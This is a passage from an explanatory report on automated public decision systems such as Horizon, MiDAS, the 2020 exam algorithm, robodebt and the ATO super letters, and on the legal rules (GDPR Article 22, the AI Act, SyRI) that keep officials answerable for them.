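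The old rule might not have saved Misra, because its test was not demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills. Fujitsu staff would have been willing to certify Horizon, and a Fujitsu engineer did testify at her trial. When the Court of Appeal cleared 39 sub-postmasters in April 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose Horizon's faults, which made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". The presumption made this failure easier to get away with, but it did not force anyone to withhold evidence.

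Reform has been slow. In its 2025 call for evidence, the ministry suggested limiting any change to software-generated evidence, such as output from accounting programs and automated fraud detection, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. According to Law Gazette, the ministry worried that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove every device was working, which is a reasonable concern. It promised a summary of the replies "in due course".

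In February 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to bring back section 69 through an amendment to another bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The legal charity JUSTICE supported them in a briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), which argued that AI and deepfakes made safeguards more urgent. By the next debate on 10 March, also in Parallel Parliament, the plan under discussion was to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. One peer welcomed this but said it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Lord Beamish thought ministers had treated the subject as "too hard to deal with". In GRIP's undated report *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, Lord Stockwood says work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". The presumption that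 computer evidence is reliable was still in force at the time of the March debate.

### What it took to overturn Horizon

In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of investigators hired by the Post Office, reported two bugs that had affected 76 branches but said it had so far found no system-wide problems. The Post Office publicised the finding that there were no system-wide problems so far. The same month, its barrister advised that the Fujitsu engineer who had testified against Misra had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of that advice until 2020. The Post Office had stopped prosecuting sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence by 2015 but went on defending the software.

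Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, but only about £12 million was left after legal costs. Lord Beamish said that more than £100 million of public money had been spent on defending Horizon. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, and within five months Parliament had passed a law quashing the convictions.

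The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covered compensation and what Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes as the human cost of misusing computer evidence. Williams postponed the question of who was to blame. The government put a dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations online in March 2026 and last updated it on 13 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026).

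Compensation is also unfinished. A committee of MPs has urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the main schemes by the end of 2026, and Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately (the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). The 2024 law did not cover the sub-postmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted for benefit fraud with the Post Office's help. In July the department was still reviewing the cases of these sub-postmasters, who number about 100, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

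The Post Office has repeated some of this over Capture, an earlier accounting program. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had first said it had no information about Capture, but was now opposing the first appeal. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its old computers with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. Officials promoted it mainly as a way to save money and find more fraud, so it is a weak example of a neutrality claim. But it let the agency accuse people of fraud without any official having concluded that they had committed it.

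MiDAS checked up to six years of claimants' reports against their employers' reports. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over its 13 weeks, much as robodebt spread a year's income over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in four weeks, lost her job, and drew $300 a week in benefits for the other nine. Averaging assigns her $400 in wages every week, so she seems to have hidden wages while claiming benefits.

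The program then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, or if her answers matched the program's rules for fraud, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so if the agency decided she had no right to any of her $2,700, she would owe $13,500 in total, plus interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

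The agency later checked 22,427 of its findings in a first review and found that 93% were wrong. By August 2017 it had reviewed 62,784.

| | Fraud findings | Share withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 false accusations, or 70% of the total. Some of the accused may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, because a finding of fraud also requires intent. The second row is more worrying for anyone who relies on a human check, because staff who took part in a decision still put their names to thousands of false findings. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

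Grant Bauserman received a letter in December 2014 saying that he owed more than $19,000. The agency took his tax refunds the following June. He sued in September 2015, and three weeks later the agency withdrew the finding. That August, it had stopped letting the computer decide alone, four months after other claimants and a trade union had sued in federal court.

Repairing the damage took much longer. The state refunded about $21 million by 2017. In Bauserman's case, it argued first that he had sued too late, and then that he could not claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in 2022. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

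### The exam grades of 2020

When the pandemic closed England's schools, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual used an algorithm to do this. Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the class from strongest to weakest. For larger classes, the algorithm used the teachers' rankings but not their grades.

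Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils. In the previous three years, 10% of its chemistry pupils got an A*, 20% an A, 40% a B and 30% a C. The algorithm therefore hands out two A*s, four As, eight Bs and six Cs, in order of rank. The teachers had proposed four A*s, six As, six Bs and four Cs. The pupils ranked third and fourth drop from A* to A, the next four to lose out drop from A to B, and two more drop from B to C. Eight of the 20 have lost a grade, and none of them can do anything about it, because the limit comes from pupils who left before them. (The real algorithm also adjusted for how well this year's class had done in earlier exams.)

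Pupils in classes of five or fewer received their teachers' grades. Teachers tend to grade generously, and private schools have more small classes, so private school pupils gained most.

Outsiders had foreseen problems. In April, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts, but the regulator wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought would stop them from speaking about the method for years. On 11 July, the House of Commons education committee warned of possible bias and asked Ofqual to publish its method. Huy Duong, the father of a pupil in Warrington, used published figures to predict that 39% of A-level grades would fall, and newspapers reported his estimate before results day.

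On 13 August 2020, about 280,000 A-level grades in England came out lower than teachers had proposed, and Boris Johnson called the results robust. Two days later Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told *The Times* that there would be "no U-turn, no change". On 17 August he gave every pupil the teachers' grade if it was higher. On 26 August Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" but did not mention that it had closely followed Williamson's direction to the exam regulator, Ofqual.

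Ofqual's aim was defensible, because the teachers' grades were unfair to pupils in other years. Nearly 40% of A-level entries got an A or A* under those grades, up from about 25% in 2019. A minister could have argued for the trade-off openly in the spring.

### The five cases compared

| | First warning | Official denial or defence | End of use | Remedy | Who lost office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
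| Horizon | Sub-postmasters, from 2000 | Post Office calls it robust until the 2019 judgment | Prosecutions stop by 2015 | Settlement in 2019, convictions quashed in 2024, compensation continuing | No minister. The chief executive left in 2019, before the judgment, and lost an honour in 2024 |
| MiDAS | Lawsuit, April 2015, at the latest | State contests damages until 2022 | Computer-only findings stop in August 2015 | $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | The agency's director moved to another post in 2017 |
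| Exam grades | MPs' committee, July 2020 | "No U-turn, no change", 15 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | Teachers' grades where higher | The heads of Ofqual and of the education department's civil service. Williamson stayed until 2021 |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, 2014; welfare groups, 2016 | "The system is working", January 2017 | November 2019 | Refunds, cancelled debts and two settlements | No minister at the time. Voters removed the government in 2022 |
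| Dutch childcare benefits | A deputy ombudsman, 2013 | Letter denying selection by nationality, July 2017 | Repayment rule, October 2019; model, November 2019 | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | A state secretary in 2019 and the cabinet in 2021, though Rutte returned as prime minister |

The dates of first warning are not quite comparable. Government lawyers gave their warning about robodebt in private, and someone probably complained about MiDAS before April 2015. Stopping a system is also separate from repairing the harm. Michigan stopped its system within months of the first lawsuit, then fought over compensation for seven years.

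### Why the grades took days and Horizon took years

The pupils got their results on the same morning. By comparing them with their friends' results and their teachers' expectations, they knew straight away that something had gone wrong with the whole system. A sub-postmaster, by contrast, could see only her own till. Parents and MPs of every party heard from pupils in the same week, and the Scottish government had set a precedent by reversing a similar scheme on 11 August.

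Nobody thought the pupils had cheated, but in the other four cases the state or the Post Office had accused people of dishonesty or treated them as suspects. That damaged their credibility as witnesses and kept them quiet. People whose neighbours think they are thieves are unlikely to look for others in the same position, and some sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting on condition that they did not blame Horizon. Stigma may explain as much of the delay as what officials said about computers.

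Money also affected how governments responded to errors. Australia's government had included robodebt's savings in its budget, and the penalties from MiDAS went into a state fund that grew from about $3 million to about $155 million. Giving up the exam algorithm cost the Treasury little because universities had to find the extra places and the replacement grades were already on file. Compensation for Horizon, by contrast, has cost more than £1 billion.

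The Post Office also had a legal reason for silence. If it admitted a bug in one case, it would have to reopen others, so the pressure to stay silent grew with each conviction. Robodebt's officials were in a similar position once they had collected money based on averaged income. In August 2020 nobody had yet gone to prison or repaid anything because of a grade, so Williamson could change course before the consequences became irreversible. University admissions also gave him a deadline.

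None of these causes requires a neutrality claim. The strongest claims also didn't go with the longest delays, which we would expect if the claims were the main cause. Johnson explicitly praised the grades, and the government gave way in four days. Dutch officials made no general claim about computers, but they kept a discriminatory indicator for five years after a deputy ombudsman had questioned it. Courts can also take many years to correct an error that didn't involve a computer. The Birmingham Six, whom an English court wrongly convicted of pub bombings in 1975, stayed in prison until 1991.

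These five cases became famous because they went badly wrong, so they cannot prove that claims of neutrality delayed the correction of errors. An agency that called its software impartial but quickly found and fixed a fault would get little attention. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need a full list of one country's automated systems, including the ones that worked, and would then compare how long agencies took to correct errors when officials had called the system neutral and when they had not.

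Documents from within a case are better evidence because they can connect a specific claim to a specific decision. Misra's jury heard that Horizon was robust and did not hear about the bug. Davey refused a meeting after the Post Office had vouched for the software. In both instances, the claim helped prevent questioning that could have exposed the fault earlier. How much earlier is uncertain, since the Post Office could have gone on hiding the bugs from a more sceptical minister.

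### Australia's superannuation letters

In November 2026 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) paused a set of letters after critics compared them with robodebt. Australian employers must pay a share of each worker's wages into a pension (superannuation) fund, and they owe the ATO a charge if they pay late or too little. The ATO compares its data on wages and contributions, and writes to employers who seem to have underpaid.

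Tse (2026), in *‘Aggressive’ SGC letters from the ATO come rolling in*, reported accountants' complaints on 21 September. In Tse's *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga* (2026), a restructuring expert later described more than 30 letters warning owners that they risked an audit unless they paid or proved the ATO's data wrong. The demand resembles the one made under robodebt. If a café paid its cook's super but the fund recorded the payment under another business's number, the ATO's data would show wages without a contribution, and the café would have to sort out someone else's mistake.

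The shadow treasurer, Tim Wilson, took up the complaints, and senators questioned the ATO on 28 October. Its second commissioner, Jeremy Hirschhorn, said that the ATO had used "what would be described as AI for decades" but that this was separate from its data matching. Accountants Daily's *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (2026) reports that the ATO also says it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what a taxpayer owes. This puts the responsibility on people rather than the computer, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Robodebt didn't need AI either, and an employer who receives a wrong letter wants to know whether anyone checked the match before sending it.

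On 17 November the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said the ATO had paused the letters "as they improve those processes". Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*, reports that the ATO answered the comparison with Robodebt by citing its results. It had collected A$2.2 billion in super charges, and more than A$7 billion, or nearly 6%, of the A$120 billion that employers owe workers' funds each year still went unpaid. This is a serious reply, because a letter to an employer who has underpaid protects a worker's pension, and each month of the pause harms people who may not know they are losing money. The ATO (2025) had earlier reported that it returned A$1.1 billion to nearly a million people's funds in 2024–25, when it sent more than 200,000 reminders and prompts.

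The letters also differed from robodebt in that they were warnings, known as "nudge" letters, and went to employers, who have to keep payroll records and often have an accountant. Brownlee (2026), in *ATO clarifies compliance approach for incoming Payday Super regime*, reported that a deputy commissioner, Emma Rosenzweig, had said in May that the ATO would not act on every mismatch under new rules for paying super. If the letters went out without much checking, that assurance meant little to the businesses that received them.

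The pause came eight weeks after the accountants' complaints appeared in print, whereas robodebt continued for almost three years after welfare groups had explained what was wrong with it. Australian officials may have learned from robodebt, but the ATO had also paused letters in November 2023, when tax agents complained about notices of debts of a few cents (King 2023, *ATO slams brakes on debts campaign in face of backlash*). The Tax Ombudsman's *Letters from the ATO* (2025) found that the ATO could take several years to consider and act on feedback about its letters.

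The speed probably had more to do with who was complaining. Small businesses had accountants, a trade press and the shadow treasurer on their side, and a week after the pause they sent a convoy of lorries around Parliament House to protest against the ATO's wider pursuit of tax debts (Santhebennur (2026), in *Small businesses rally against ATO crackdown*). Few people on welfare benefits in 2016 could have done that. Thirty bad letters also can't show whether the comparison with robodebt is fair. To find out, the ATO would have to check a random sample of the letters and publish how many were wrong.

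## Which rules keep a person answerable for an automated decision?

No single rule keeps a person answerable for an automated decision. Officials and companies have avoided responsibility in several ways: one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, a supplier keeps its method secret, or a clerk signs for a result he has no power to change. European law now deals with the first two fairly well. The usual remedy for the third is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the computer proposes, but this often fails. Australia held a royal commission on robodebt but still has no general law on automated decisions.

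### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a general ban, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

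The word "solely" leaves room for evasion. In Germany a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets and that its clients made the actual decisions. A lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at a score, so neither company would have given her a full explanation.

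In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. A scoring company like SCHUFA can therefore no longer avoid the rules on such decisions by pointing to the bank. It needs to come under one of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on them, and the person it scores can ask it for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

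How far the ruling reaches depends on how closely lenders follow the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the score counted as a decision because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice did not say what percentage of cases would be enough. If a benefits agency's staff stop payments in 97 of every 100 cases that a program flags, a claimant has a strong argument that the program decided, but the argument is much weaker if they stop payments in only 40.

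The Dutch childcare benefits model would be a hard case. It only selected applications for checks, but a check could delay payment on a new application for months, so parents could argue that the selection itself significantly affected them.

Governments will mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, since they can propose the law they need. The Court limited this exception too. Such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision, and the agency must take measures against errors and discrimination. The government must also get the law passed, a step the officials behind robodebt avoided.

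These protections may change, because a separate EU proposal would amend the GDPR. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that disagreement about the proposal's content delayed a vote planned for 29 June.

### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and a second court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the company must tell her.

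In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that makes an automated decision about a person must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. One suitable method is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

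Suppose the operator requires a score of 60 and a customer gets 58. She lost five points because the credit company recorded three addresses for her in two years. A useful explanation is that with one address she would have scored 63 and got the contract. If two of the addresses belong to someone with the same name, she knows what to correct.

Such explanations would have embarrassed the Dutch benefits division. Its staff would have had to tell some parents that their risk scores would have been lower if they were Dutch citizens, and people outside the division might have learned years earlier that it used citizenship as an indicator.

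The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access outright. A rule like this would have helped the Houston teachers, whose school district rated them with a program that its maker kept secret.

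An explanation of this kind covers one person's data but not why the operator chose a threshold of 60 instead of 55, so the operator can still leave that choice undefended. Few people will pursue the matter. In a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, the Vienna court sent its questions to the EU's Court of Justice in February 2022 and waited three years for an answer.

### What the SyRI judgment achieved

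Courts can also strike down the law behind a system. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch scheme for detecting benefit and tax fraud. Public bodies could pool their records on a neighbourhood's residents, and a risk model flagged people for investigation. The state did not tell people they had been flagged, and it kept the model secret so that fraudsters could not learn to avoid it.

The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud, but objected that outsiders could not check how SyRI worked and that the law had too few safeguards to compensate. The state had assured them that SyRI was a fairly simple comparison of records. The judges said they could not verify this because the state had not shown them the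 model. In 1974, by contrast, the New York judge who heard the case about fire companies largely trusted officials' account of their model.

At the time, OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from the Netherlands on digital welfare states and human rights* called the judgment "a clear victory" for the plaintiffs and for people in the poor neighbourhoods that SyRI had targeted. Critics have since found the victory rather hollow, with good evidence. The judgment covered only one law and did not affect other agencies' models. The Dutch student finance agency kept using a risk profile to choose students for home visits until 2023, when journalists showed that most of the students investigated had a migration background. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a wider law on sharing data between agencies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

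If a court rejects a law for lack of safeguards, parliament can still pass another with more of them. Parliament had also approved SyRI's legal basis, so a vote doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined the model. But the SyRI judgment established that a government can lose a case because of its secrecy. In England, by contrast, courts still presume that a computer was working correctly.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

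The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than Article 22 in one respect, because it also covers decisions in which a person has the last word. It has a list of high-risk uses, including deciding who gets or keeps public benefits, grading students and scoring credit. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. A public body that uses one must:

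- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- assess the effect on people's rights before first using the system
- tell the people affected that it is using the system
- on request, explain to someone harmed by a decision what part the system played and the main elements of the decision

An agency therefore couldn't refuse an explanation on the ground that an official had signed the decision.

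These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, the rules for the listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so people probably can't make much use of it before then. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using.

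The Act wouldn't have covered all the cases described so far, even if it had been in force where and when they happened. Its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so robodebt's averaging would probably have escaped it. The GDPR's ban has no such limit, since dividing a year's income by 26 is still automated processing when a program does it. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out evaluating tenders, so even if Albania were in the EU, a program like Diella would not count as high-risk merely because it scored bids.

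### Australia after the royal commission

The robodebt royal commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek a review, agencies would explain in plain language on their websites that they use automation and how it works, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

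The government promised to consider the framework and the auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised it seven months later. In July 2026, three years after the commission reported, the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework.

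Meanwhile, in August 2026, Parliament passed a law allowing more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the bill let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, called it "baffling" that the bill would enable automated decisions in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards. They wanted it to specify which decisions are safe to automate. Weisenberger (2026) writes in *Robodebt encore?* that the law removes the right of appeal. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, made the narrower criticism that an automated decision would be harder to review.

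Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, tried to fill the gap with a bill on 7 September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally bar them from automating discretionary judgements. Chaney (2026) reports on her website that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

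From 10 December 2026, a new duty will require organisations to state in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people, even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. This should improve disclosure. In January the information commissioner's office reported that only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. But a general notice won't tell a pensioner that a program made the decision in her case.

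In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also proposed an AI safety regulator. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) describes powers over AI companies and their models, so the regulator doesn't look like the auditor of government decisions that the commission wanted.

*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) tests the post-Robodebt reforms on a hypothetical flawed scheme, starting with how citizens would discover that automation might be the problem.

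### When the human in the loop has no power

In November 2025 Australia's health department made a computer tool mandatory for classifying older people's need for care. Human assessors collect the information, and the tool sets the level of funding. Some people asked to be reassessed because their health had got worse, but the tool put them on a lower level and the assessors could not override it. The department has received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill that would make the tool support the assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it.

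Anyone watching an assessment would have seen a professional ask questions and fill in a form, and might have assumed she decided the outcome. She was also the person the family knew, so if the result was wrong, she could easily have become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she didn't control.

Ben Green (2021) found the same weakness in the rules themselves. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to the computer, or to overrule it in the wrong cases. The policies also make an unreliable algorithm look safe enough to use. When it causes harm, agencies and suppliers can avoid accountability by pointing to the overseer. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him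 on a more ordinary reason for failure, that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

The threshold for flagging cases partly determines how long caseworkers have to review each one. The benefits agency discussed earlier would flag 11,400 claims at a lower threshold and 2,960 at a higher one. Suppose ten caseworkers have 20 working days to review them all, at seven and a half hours a day. At the lower threshold, each would have to review 57 files a day, or about one every eight minutes. At the higher threshold, each would review about 15 a day, or one every half hour. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, whoever picked the lower threshold has also made proper human review impossible, though the agency can still say that a human checks every case.

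Besides enough time, a reviewer needs to know why the program flagged the file and must be able to change the result without asking the supplier. Disagreeing with the program must also be as safe for the reviewer as agreeing with it. If managers question caseworkers who clear a flagged claimant but never those who stop a payment, most caseworkers will learn to stop payments.

A signature on a file is little proof that anyone reviewed it properly, as Michigan's false fraud findings showed. An agency can check whether its reviews are genuine by counting how often staff disagree with the program. At the lower threshold, 86% of flagged claims are correct, so careful caseworkers should clear about 86 in every 100. If they clear ten, they are mostly accepting the program's flags. The agency can only make this comparison if it has checked a random sample of claims for errors.

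Giving staff more power also brings back the favours and poorly informed guesses that a formula removes. A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers change any result but require them to record their name and reason, so that someone can later look for patterns.

Green proposes moving the main check to before the system starts. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight it plans works. Its case would then need public, democratic review and approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, when they can still decide against it. The process would be slow, and a legislature might approve a bad proposal without much scrutiny. But members who had read the evidence on aged care would at least have learned that assessors couldn't override the tool, and could have asked the minister why.

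### Four questions for a neutrality claim

A legislator or journalist who hears that a machine is neutral can ask who is responsible for it without understanding its code. The answer won't show whether the machine is more impartial than an official, which takes independent evidence.

1. Who chose the rule? The answer should name an office or a person, and cover the data and the threshold as well as the formula. Ask what the alternatives were and how many people each would have affected. "The supplier recommended it" identifies an adviser, and someone in government still accepted the advice.

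2. Who can change it? Start with the person who answers complaints. If she can't alter a result, ask who can, how long it takes and when they last did it. If only the supplier can, ask who signed that contract.

3. Who can appeal? People can't appeal if they don't know that a program was involved or what it counted against them. Ask whether a successful appeal can change the rule for everyone in the same position, which it did not under robodebt.

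4. Who pays for errors? Ask whether a claimant keeps her money while the agency checks, and who bears the cost if it was wrong. Ask also whether the budget already counts on the money, as it did with robodebt, because the government then loses income by admitting a mistake.
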